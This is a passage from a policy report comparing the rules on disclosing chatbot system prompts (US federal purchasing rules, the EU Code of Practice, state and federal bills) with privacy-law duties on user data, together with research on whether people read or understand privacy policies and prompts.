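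System prompts are relevant to that exception. Section 4(a)(ii) directs the White House budget office to let vendors show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A vendor could therefore keep its prompt secret and disclose evaluations instead. The section also covers only ideological judgments. An instruction to save a user's interests as memories isn't one, so the order gives a vendor no reason to disclose it.

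The details followed in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memo M-26-04. Whenever an agency seeks to buy a language model, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards, which are summaries of how the developer trained and tested the product and what risks it found
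- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

System prompts are on a second, longer list, which an agency may use if it decides it needs more information. The Office is mainly interested in prompts that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An agency can also ask resellers for any prompts they have added to another company's model.

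Neither list covers what happens to users' chats. The data card comes closest, but the Office describes the cards mostly in terms of training, risks and test scores. It also notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card, so a vendor could probably comply with a model card alone. An official who wants to know how long a vendor keeps chats would have to rely on agencies' separate privacy rules.

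The order's exception lets a developer build in a judgment that the user can readily access, but the disclosures go to the agency. Someone using a chatbot on a government website cannot readily access a prompt in the agency's files, and neither the order nor the memo requires the agency to publish it. A journalist could request the prompt under the Freedom of Information Act, although that law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information.

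Vendors have a financial reason to comply. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract for noncompliance must also pay the cost of decommissioning the model. The order creates no rights that anyone, including members of the public, can enforce against the government. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

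A single contract can require disclosure about both instructions and data. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, goes further than the memo from which it takes its title. Its standard clause requires a contractor to document its data handling, privacy protections and security controls for every AI system it supplies, and to describe on request any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. The letter also says that contracts should stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without explicit permission. Consumers usually have to opt out to get similar protection.

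The clause is weaker on changes. A contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation if they are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. The list does not include data retention. A new line in the system prompt would require notice only if it changed a safety policy or the way the system moderates content. For now, the Department of Energy also exempts its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

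### The system prompt in the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign it may show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on prompts, is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

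Under Measure 7.1 of that chapter, a company that has signed must write a report on each such model before placing it on the market. The report must specify how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The report must also provide the system prompt.

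The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.7 requires companies to give the Office access without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies may provide access through either a public link or a secure channel. Under Measure 10.2, they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safety measures. It does not have to include the prompt, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information.

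The AI Office may therefore hold prompts that the public has never seen. OpenAI and Google signed the code, but neither publishes its main chatbot's prompts. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 7.1, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that companies must give the AI Office the prompts for all their own products that use the model, including websites, mobile apps and the API. He infers this from the report's purpose, which is to help the Office judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate. For example, the chat prompt for Grok 4 told the model to take a non-partisan viewpoint when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but the API prompt did not. An official who saw only the API prompt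 would miss a possible safeguard against manipulation.

This is a good argument, but it is one researcher's reading and doesn't bind the AI Office. On the same reading, companies don't have to supply the prompts that outside developers write, because companies can't foresee those prompts before they release the model. So the Office would see the prompt for ChatGPT itself, but generally not the prompt for a pharmacy's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model.

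The report can also go out of date. Chan argues that the prompts a company submits must match those in use, since the code defines a system prompt as text that the model receives before a user interaction begins. But Measure 7.6 doesn't require an update for every edit. A company must update its report if something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a material change in what the model can do. It must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, including when a model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. Anthropic and xAI have each revised prompts several times within six months, so the AI Office could easily hold outdated prompts.

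The *Code of Practice* includes risks to privacy and personal data among the examples that companies should consider when they identify systemic risks. A company might therefore have to consider whether its model could help someone track people on a large scale. But the measures on the model report don't require the company to tell users how long it keeps their chats.

### Laws and bills of 2026

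American states considered many chatbot laws in 2026, and a number of them have "transparency" requirements, though they usually use the word in a different sense from this report. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which sorts the bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, uses "transparency" for rules that require a company to tell users they are talking to an AI and not a human, and lists data protection separately. Utah, California, Colorado and Maine have all enacted or amended laws of this kind, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. A company could comply with such a rule by having its chatbot state that it is an AI at the start of every conversation, and still keep both its prompt and its data practices obscure.

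The best-known laws contain no rule on prompts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, but not their system prompts. A more obscure bill may well contain a rule on prompts, since Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills that year.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed many more technology bills in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules on AI auditors, children's safety, data centres and employment. None of the laws it describes requires a company to publish a prompt, but one, SB 947, gives workers a limited right to learn about data. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that an employer that relies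 primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must notify the worker afterwards and, on request, describe the employee data behind the decision. The worker can therefore get an explanation specific to their own case, which neither a published prompt nor a general privacy policy can provide.

A bill in Congress would require companies to disclose information about both a model's intended behaviour and user data. Three members of the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, in March 2026. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, to write rules for companies with large AI models, including those whose models have more than ten million monthly users. The companies would have to disclose whether and how they collect and retain data during inference, which the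 bill defines as a user operating the model to produce a result. They would also have to describe their efforts to align the model with a technical standard or with a model specification that covers intended behaviour.

The bill doesn't explicitly mention system prompts, and it leaves many details to the FTC. It would require companies to publish their disclosures on their websites in a consumer-friendly format, and the FTC to host a central page with similar information in machine-readable form. A woman comparing how long two chatbots keep questions about pregnancy tests might then find both answers in one place. Companies could redact material to protect security, but they would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. "Fully open-source" models would be exempt, although a company that offers a chatbot built on one can store its users' chats as easily as any other company.

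Four senators from both parties introduced another bill in September. It would require public disclosures about user data, safeguards and risks (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*). The FTC would enforce this bill too (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Neither bill is law. Industry groups have asked for a single federal transparency rule in place of several state ones (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*), which may help the bills pass. But also in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

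### Data duties in Europe

The law on data is older and much more detailed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 to any company that offers services to people in the EU and handles their personal data. Four of its articles cover most of what a chatbot user can find out.

Article 12 requires a company to use clear and plain language, and to normally answer a person's request within one month, free of charge.

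Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them, including the purposes and legal basis for using the data, the recipients or categories of recipients, and how long it will keep the data. If it can't give a period, it must state the criteria it uses to set one. It must also explain people's rights, including the right to complain to a regulator. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell them first.

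Article 14 sets similar duties for data that comes from a source other than the person it is about, who may never have used a chatbot. If a user types in her sister's medical history, the company may hold personal data about the sister, who has seen no privacy notice. The article excuses companies from informing people individually when doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a chatbot company would very probably rely on that exception.

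Article 15 gives people a right of access, so the woman who asked about pregnancy tests can ask the company whether it holds data about her, get a copy, and find out why the company uses the data, how long it keeps it and who receives it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask are generally entitled to know the recipients' actual identities. Even if a privacy policy mentions only "advertising partners", the company generally has to name them if she asks.

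She might obtain part of her deployed prompt this way. When software fills template variables with her name, her city or a remembered fact, those words are personal data. In another 2023 case, the Court held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, which can include extracts from documents if the person needs them to understand the data. If the company had stored the filled-in prompt, she could argue that she is entitled to the passages about her and perhaps some of the surrounding text. She would have a much weaker claim to the rest, such as the rules on tone. No court appears to have decided such a case about a chatbot.

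The GDPR comes closest to requiring companies to disclose instructions in its rules on automated decisions. If a company uses software alone to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, it must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data, in terms that person can understand. If a bank let a language model decide on loans, the bank might have to reveal the substance of the prompt. An ordinary conversation about pregnancy tests would not trigger this duty.

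European lawmakers may narrow some of these rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also excuse companies from giving some privacy notices when they have good reason to think people already know the information. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states must agree before the changes can take effect.

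### California's privacy notices

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most duties to describe data practices come from the states. California's Consumer Privacy Act applies to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data, which the large chatbot companies exceed. A business must tell people, at or before collection, which categories of personal information it collects, why, and whether it sells or shares them. Since 2023 it has also had to state how long it intends to keep each category, or the criteria it uses to decide.

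A business must update its full privacy policy at least once a year. It can't collect new categories of information, or use existing information for incompatible purposes, without giving notice. Californians can ask for the specific information a business holds about them, and they can have it corrected or, with exceptions, deleted. They can also opt out of its sale. The law is weaker than the GDPR on disclosing who receives the information, because a business can usually describe recipients by category even when someone asks.

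New regulations under the Act took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or health care, must notify people beforehand and explain the technology's logic on request. A general chatbot that answers questions will usually fall outside these rules, but an employer that uses the same model to rank applicants might have to follow them.

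The state's attorney general and its privacy agency enforce the Act. Individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches. Someone who found that a company had misstated its retention period could therefore complain, but couldn't sue the company under the Act.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal law doesn't generally require companies to have a privacy policy, but it does punish them for breaking the promises in one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC has applied it to privacy statements for more than two decades.

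Several Federal Trade Commission cases involved conduct that a chatbot company might also engage in. In 2021 the commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with users' images. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' deletion requests. These cases matter to AI users because they concern retention and training, the practices that outsiders find hardest to observe.

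The FTC has also acted against quiet changes of terms. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' information, then rented it out, and later rewrote its policy to allow this for data it already held. In 2023 it brought a similar case against 1Health.io, a genetic testing firm that had changed its policy to allow more data sharing and applied the change to existing customers without notifying them or getting their consent. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start training AI on people's data and announce this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms.

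A company can still change its practices for data it collects in the future if it is honest about the change. Section 5 is much better at stopping a company from breaking a clear promise than at making it give one, and a company that promises only to keep data "as long as necessary" has made a promise that is hard to break.

The rules are stricter for children under 13. The FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires them to publish a written retention policy. It covers services aimed at children and services whose operators know that a user is a child. A general chatbot could easily fall outside the rule if the company running it doesn't know a user's age.

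### Disclosure of training data

Other laws cover training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary must include the sources of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the data was collected. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, which the *Code of Practice* distinguishes from the confidential documents that companies prepare for the AI Office.

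Such summaries describe the data used to develop a model, not how a company handles an individual user's data, though they can easily be mistaken for privacy notices. A user who reads that a developer's datasets include personal information can't tell whether any of it is hers, how long the company keeps today's chat, or which trackers receive the chat's title.

The two subjects overlap when a company trains on its users' chats. The European Commission's template for the public summary includes a question about whether the provider trained the model on data from users' interactions with it or with the provider's other services. Many privacy policies say only that a company "may" do this, so a "yes" would be useful confirmation. But the answer would cover users as a group, so someone who had opted out would learn nothing new about her own chats.

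A company that publishes its prompts may still oppose these laws. xAI had published its prompts, but in December 2025 it sued California to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would violate its freedom of speech and force it to reveal trade secrets. These positions are consistent if xAI considers its datasets more valuable than its prompts, which seems likely.

### The rules compared

The table compares the main rules on instructions with those on data. It leaves out the FTC Act because the Act doesn't list what companies must disclose.

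| | US federal purchasing (prompts) | EU code, Measure 7.1 (prompts) | GDPR (data) | California privacy law (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory or voluntary** | Mandatory for agencies, and for vendors that want their contracts | Voluntary to sign, although the AI Act itself is binding | Mandatory | Mandatory for businesses above certain thresholds |
| **Prescribed content** | Usage policy, cards, user resources and a feedback channel. Prompts only if the agency asks | The system prompt, with the model's principles, priorities and refusal topics | Purposes, legal basis, recipients, retention and rights | Categories of data, purposes, retention, and whether the business sells or shares the data |
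| **Audience** | The purchasing agency | The EU's AI Office | The people whose data the company holds | Consumers in California |
| **Notice of change** | Depends on the contract | When the case for acceptable risk weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Before the company uses data for a new purpose | Before new categories or incompatible purposes, with a yearly update of the policy |
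| **Individual rights** | None | None | Access, correction, deletion, objection, complaint and compensation | Access, correction, deletion and opting out of sale. Lawsuits only over certain breaches |
| **Maximum penalties** | Loss of payment or of the contract, plus decommissioning costs | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if it is intentional or involves a child under 16 |

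The row on individual rights shows the largest difference. A user has several legal claims to information about her data, but neither set of rules on prompts gives her a claim to see a chatbot's instructions, even if those instructions affected the advice she received. It is less clear how well companies honour the data claims, because privacy regulators can investigate only a fraction of the companies they supervise.

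The fines associated with the code come from the AI Act, so the Commission would have to show that a company breached the Act, and a missing prompt might not be enough on its own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a test case.

### One prompt line and one retention period

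Suppose a company publishes its prompt, has signed the EU code and supplies a chatbot to the Department of Energy. It makes two changes on the same day. It adds a line to its prompt telling the model to keep answers about health under 100 words. It also starts keeping chats for five years instead of 30 days, including chats already stored.

The new line in the prompt could easily affect users. For example, a short answer about pregnancy tests might omit that a test taken too early can give a false negative. But no law requires the company to tell users about the line or to update its page of published prompts.

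The government bodies may not hear of it either. The Department of Energy is entitled to advance notice only if the line counts as a material change to a safety policy or a content moderation setting. The department could argue that shorter health answers are less accurate, and the company could reply that it changed only the style. The AI Office would probably have to wait for the next regular report, because a word limit on health answers hardly affects the large-scale risks the code addresses. If the company had instead deleted a line telling the model to refuse questions about biological weapons, it might well have had to reassess the risks before releasing the change.

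The new retention period has more legal consequences. In the EU, the company must state the new period to anyone whose data it collects from that Monday on. It also needs a reason for keeping the chats, because the GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than their purposes require. If the reason is to train models, and the company hadn't given that purpose before, it must have a legal basis for the training and inform existing users before the training starts. Article 13 has no equally explicit rule for cases where a company extends the period but keeps the same purposes. However, European regulators have said in their guidelines that companies should actively tell people about important changes well before they take effect.

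In California, the company has to revise the retention period in its notice, and it can't keep the information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. Elsewhere in the United States, users may have to rely on the FTC, which would look mainly at the old chats because the company collected them under a promise to delete them after 30 days. If the company quietly edited its policy and kept those chats for five years, the case would look a lot like Gateway Learning and 1Health.io. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company applied the new period only to new chats and announced it clearly.

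Under the law, users who read the notice are therefore more likely to learn about the extra years of storage than about the word limit.

### Whether a false prompt is deceptive

A company that voluntarily publishes a prompt still has to tell the truth about it. The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The test is not limited to privacy policies. It can also cover a page headed "system prompt," because a company that publishes one is making a factual claim about its product. But the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a published prompt, so what follows applies general principles.

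The easiest case for the FTC would be a fabricated prompt that hides something users care about. For example, a company might publish a neutral prompt but deploy one instructing the model to recommend a sponsor's pregnancy tests. Users would reasonably take the published prompt as evidence that nobody had paid for the advice. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, and here it could easily show why the claim mattered to users.

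An outdated prompt is harder to judge. If xAI changed its deployed prompts during the months when it did not update its repository, a regulator could say that it broke its promise to keep the published ones current. xAI could answer that GitHub shows the date of every update, so a reasonable reader would notice the age of the files. It could also argue that too few people choose a chatbot by its prompt for the difference to be material. That argument would be harder to make because xAI itself said that publishing the prompts should strengthen trust in Grok.

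Publishing a partial prompt with an honest label is probably legally safe. Anthropic notes that its published version covers only some chats, so a reader who has seen that note can't easily complain that other chats use different text. Labeling the same text "the complete instructions for Claude" would be much riskier. This gives companies an odd incentive to be vague about what a published prompt covers, because the vaguer they are, the less likely they are to deceive anyone in the legal sense.

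Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. They can sue under some state laws, but California's unfair competition law, for example, requires them to have lost money or property, which is hard to show when a chatbot is free.

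A false prompt could put a company at greater legal risk if the company gave it to the government. The budget office wants agencies to treat required disclosures as material to payment. A vendor that knowingly gave an agency a false prompt and then billed for the chatbot might face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. The government would still have to show that the prompt mattered to its decision to pay, because the Supreme Court has held that calling a requirement material in a contract doesn't settle whether it is. In Europe, the Commission can fine a company that supplies misleading information in response to a formal request under the AI Act. Neither law appears to have been used this way over a system prompt.

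Prompts could also serve as evidence in an ordinary privacy case. For example, the audit of 88 products found an instruction to hide the use of personal information. The company might defend that instruction as a matter of style if the product's privacy policy clearly disclosed the use. But if the policy didn't mention it or was misleading, the instruction would help a regulator show that the company meant to conceal it.

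## Do people read and understand system prompts or privacy policies?

The law gives users better access to information about their data than to a chatbot's instructions, but this helps only if they read what companies write. For almost twenty years, researchers have studied how people treat privacy policies, and the results are discouraging. There is much less evidence on system prompts, and most of it is about what people say they want.

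### The time it takes to read a policy

The best-known estimate dates from 2008. American regulators were then relying largely on the industry to regulate itself. Websites would post privacy policies, and consumers would read them and choose the sites with the best terms. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how much time this would take if people actually did it:

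- The policies of the 75 most popular websites had a typical length of 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education, one policy takes about ten minutes.
- The average American internet user visited about 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. After an adjustment for repeat visits, this came to 1,462 different sites a year.
- Reading 1,462 policies at ten minutes each takes 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

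"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" estimates that an American internet user would need 181 to 304 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. Its conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match the paper's own arithmetic. The paper values this time at $781 billion a year across the United States, where companies were spending about $21 billion a year on online advertising.

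The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly figures, and they assumed that a person's visits overlap no more over a year than over four weeks. This assumption probably makes the total too high, although they thought the total might be too low.

The estimate of time per policy is more reliable, and may even be too low, because getting answers from a policy can take longer than reading it straight through. In a separate online study, the researchers asked 212 people to find answers in one of six policies. Finding the company's street address, which was always near the end, took about six minutes. Answering five questions, such as whether the company could put the reader on a marketing list, took a median of 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

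For someone who uses two or three chatbots, the time needed to read each policy matters more than the yearly total for 1,462 policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that these policies are substantially longer than those of other software, require college-level reading ability and remain highly vague. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*, apparently reporting on the same study, gives an average of 3,346 words across 74 versions from 11 providers. That is about 53 per cent longer than the average software policy of 2019, and would take 13 minutes to read at the speed McDonald and Cranor used.

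*Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, September 2026) gives a higher figure for the leading models, more than 20 minutes, which would mean over 5,000 words at the same reading speed. The policies may have grown since 2025, or the two figures may cover different companies or assume different reading speeds. Either way, chatbot policies aren't drastically longer than those of other popular services. *Privacy policy comparison reveals half have poor readability*, an analysis of 75 leading apps and websites by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, gives an average of 4,000 words and 16 minutes.

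A service's privacy policy is often only one of several documents to read. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, combined the terms of service and privacy policies of 70 digital services. Reading both took at least an hour for 57 of the services, and at least two hours for 34. TELUS had 123,049 words of policies, which would take about ten hours to read.

Companies also revise their policies, so a careful user has to read them again. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, new products and regulatory action prompt most changes, and many edits are to the sections on what the company itself collects, which are among those a user would most want to check.

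### What people do when they sign up

Most people skip privacy policies. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy should have taken around half an hour to read. Seventy-four per cent of participants chose a quick option that let them join without opening it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, enough time to read about 4 per cent of the text.

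Everyone then saw the terms of service. Reading them should have taken at least 15 minutes, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds. The researchers had planted clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 per cent of participants missed these clauses, and 93 per cent accepted the terms.

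Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch later repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 or over. According to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, 77.6 per cent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and those who opened it spent about 70 seconds on it. 83 per cent accepted terms of service that required them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

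These experiments may exaggerate how careless people are. Participants in a university survey could reasonably assume it was harmless, while a person about to describe her symptoms to a chatbot has more reason to be careful. But she would have to be far more careful than the NameDrop participants to learn much. Skipping the policy can also be sensible, because half an hour of reading gains her little if her only alternative to accepting is not using the service.

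A privacy policy can protect people who never read it. Regulators can punish a company for breaking its promises even if no customer has read them, and researchers and journalists can read the policy on everyone's behalf, as they do with published prompts. But when an expert warns about a company's default settings, users still have to find and change those settings themselves.

### Nissenbaum's dilemma

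In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that shortening privacy policies won't properly inform people, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. If a company describes every flow of data with all its conditions and exceptions, people are unlikely to read or understand the notice, but if it summarises, it leaves out the details that matter, such as who its business partners are, what they have promised, and how they will use the data.

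A company could tell the woman who asked about pregnancy tests that it shares limited data with service providers who help it improve the product. She could read that in five seconds, but it might be true both of a company that sends out only crash reports and of one that sends the title of her chat to an analytics firm. She could find out which the company does from a complete table of recipients, but the table might run to forty rows, with different entries for the app, the website and users who refused cookies, and she would very probably close it.

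Nissenbaum adds that the technical arrangements behind online advertising are so complicated that most website owners who use them couldn't fully explain them. This fits the earlier finding that many chatbot leaks are unintentional.

Informed consent seems to work in medicine, even though patients only partly understand the forms they sign. Nissenbaum argues that patients also trust doctors' long training, licensing boards, professional codes and a system broadly concerned with their well-being, while people online have only the notice to rely on.

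She would therefore limit what companies may do with data, whatever they write in their notices. In her theory, contextual integrity, she judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which cover who sends it, who receives it, what it is about and on what conditions it is shared. Patients expect their doctors to pass their details to a specialist but not to a marketing company. Similar expectations could apply to a chatbot that answers medical questions.

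*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of this approach, describes it as possibly the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, but observes that American state laws still mostly follow the notice-and-choice model. Users will therefore have to rely on notices for some time.

AI may partly resolve the dilemma. A company has to decide in advance what to leave out of a summary, but a user can give a chatbot the full policy and ask about the one thing she cares about. *Can gen AI be a privacy expert?*, from Auckland University of Technology, describes a test in which the university's Sumedha Mukherjee and Jairo Gutierrez had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini interpret the privacy statements of 15 New Zealand websites. On average the tools agreed with human readers about 75 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better. But no model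 can find a retention period that the company never gave, and such vagueness was one of the main problems the Stanford researchers found.

### What 109 users wanted

The best evidence on what users want from system prompts comes from a survey by Neumann and colleagues. They explained system prompts to 109 English-speaking participants, showed them real examples, and asked about values, risks, transparency and control.

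About 89 per cent of participants wanted some transparency about prompts, including 68 per cent who definitely wanted it and 21 per cent who said it depended on the situation, for example on whether the chatbot was giving medical or legal advice. About 73 per cent agreed that security risks were a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57 per cent said the same about misuse. So at least 61 per cent must have wanted some transparency while accepting that it has security risks.

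Participants were less united on what form disclosure should take. The full prompt was the most popular choice at 27 per cent, followed by a summary at 23 per cent. These figures pool choices for different moments, such as first use, a new chat or a system update, so they don't mean that only about a quarter of users want the full text. The full prompt received 47 per cent of choices for a settings page, while a summary received 39 per cent for the start of a new chat. People seem to want a short version when they start a chat and the full text available in the settings.

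Participants rated privacy the most important of 13 values for the design of system prompts, and almost 80 per cent called it extremely important. It was also among the four values they chose most often when they considered particular kinds of instruction, along with freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability.

Yet participants showed little interest in the instructions most likely to contain clues about their data. When they could pick which topics to see, only 7.6 per cent of choices went to deployment and operation, the topic that covers tools. It was the least popular of the seven topics in the researchers' classification of prompts, even though more than 70 per cent of participants had chosen privacy as an important value for it. They may not have realised that a technical passage about tools is where a company would mention that its chatbot can search old conversations.

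The sample is small, but its main weakness is that it was not random. With a random sample of users this size, the margin of error on the 89 per cent would be only about six percentage points. Almost half the participants used AI every day, and only 12 per cent had been completely unaware that system prompts exist, so people who had never heard of them are probably under-represented.

A bigger problem is that ticking a box in favour of transparency takes almost no effort. The NameDrop participants might well have said they wanted to know what they were agreeing to. The survey is good evidence that users don't regard secrecy about prompts as acceptable by default, so a company that withholds its prompt can't easily say that nobody minds. But we can't tell from it how many users would open a published prompt, and Neumann and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict a chatbot's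 behaviour from one.

### Long prompts and vague policies

Users who did open a system prompt would often have more to read than in a privacy policy. The table gives reading times for both at 250 words a minute, the speed McDonald and Cranor used.

| Document | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policy of a popular website, 2008 | 2,514 | 10 minutes |
| Average policy of 11 language model providers | 3,346 | 13 minutes |
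| Average policy of 75 leading apps and websites | 4,000 | 16 minutes |
| An Anthropic system prompt | More than 10,000 | More than 40 minutes |
| A collected copy of the Claude Fable 5 prompt | About 25,000 | About 100 minutes |

The figure of 10,000 words comes from HassanNejad's course project, *Interface-Level Transparency as a Safety Intervention in Human–LLM Interaction*, and presumably includes tool descriptions. HassanNejad calls summarising such a prompt without overwhelming users "a design problem in itself" and built a prototype called ReaLLM to explore it. Users of ReaLLM can open the complete system prompt, and a panel beside the chat shows which parts of the prompt may be influencing the current answer.

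This is a clever response to Nissenbaum's dilemma because users see only a few relevant passages at a time and can still check the rest. However, HassanNejad did not test it on users, and acknowledges two problems. A second model has to choose the passages, which requires more computing, and its choice is only a guess about why the first model answered as it did. The panel would help even less with data practices, because most of them don't affect an answer.

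Ordinary summaries of prompts have the same weakness as short privacy notices. Neumann and colleagues suggest a "Prompt Quick Guide", with a sentence explaining that the prompt tells the chatbot to put safety and accuracy first, and full details in the settings. The sentence would be easy to read, but the makers of nearly all 88 products in the earlier audit could probably display something like it, so it would not help anyone choose between the products.

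Individual sentences in system prompts are usually clearer than those in privacy policies. Almost anyone can understand an instruction to ask for a child's age and weight before discussing a dose, but even a lawyer would find it hard to say exactly what a policy allows when it permits sharing "for business purposes". Companies have a reason to write specific prompts because vague ones make a chatbot behave unpredictably, whereas a vague policy leaves the company free to do more.

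Companies write system prompts for a model, which processes every word and doesn't need headings. They can scatter the rules on one subject across thousands of words, use labels that aren't meant for human readers, and mention tools that they describe elsewhere. HassanNejad points out that even plain-language prompts contain ideas, such as guardrails, that need explaining. A user who wants to know about data retention can search a privacy policy for that heading, but she would have to read an entire prompt to be fairly sure that it never covers the subject.

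### What people infer from a prompt

People can understand every sentence of a prompt without knowing how the chatbot will behave. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 Americans to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot, then predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt.

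Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. But those who predicted more of a trait generally got more of it. The scores are imperfect, since they come from a small model that predicts some traits much better than others. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that converting the ratings to a common scale may have made participants' predictions seem too extreme. Still, these people had written the prompts themselves, and could make them as short as a sentence or two. Someone reading thousands of words by a company's engineers would probably find it harder to predict the chatbot's behaviour.

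About half the participants also saw a chart of their chatbot's predicted personality before they talked to it. They rated the chart's helpfulness at almost 6 out of 7, but it didn't make them more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they ended up with much the same chatbots as participants who hadn't seen it. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for the others.

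The evidence for this result is weak. Trust was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance, and it did so narrowly. If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The two groups also didn't differ in how much their trust rose during the session. If the result is real, it is a little worrying, because the chart increased trust without any sign of improving understanding.

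The study is about trust in a chatbot's behaviour. It matters more for transparency whether a published prompt makes people trust the company with their data. Experiments that test this are hard to find, and HassanNejad lists the effect of visible prompts on users' reliance as an open question.

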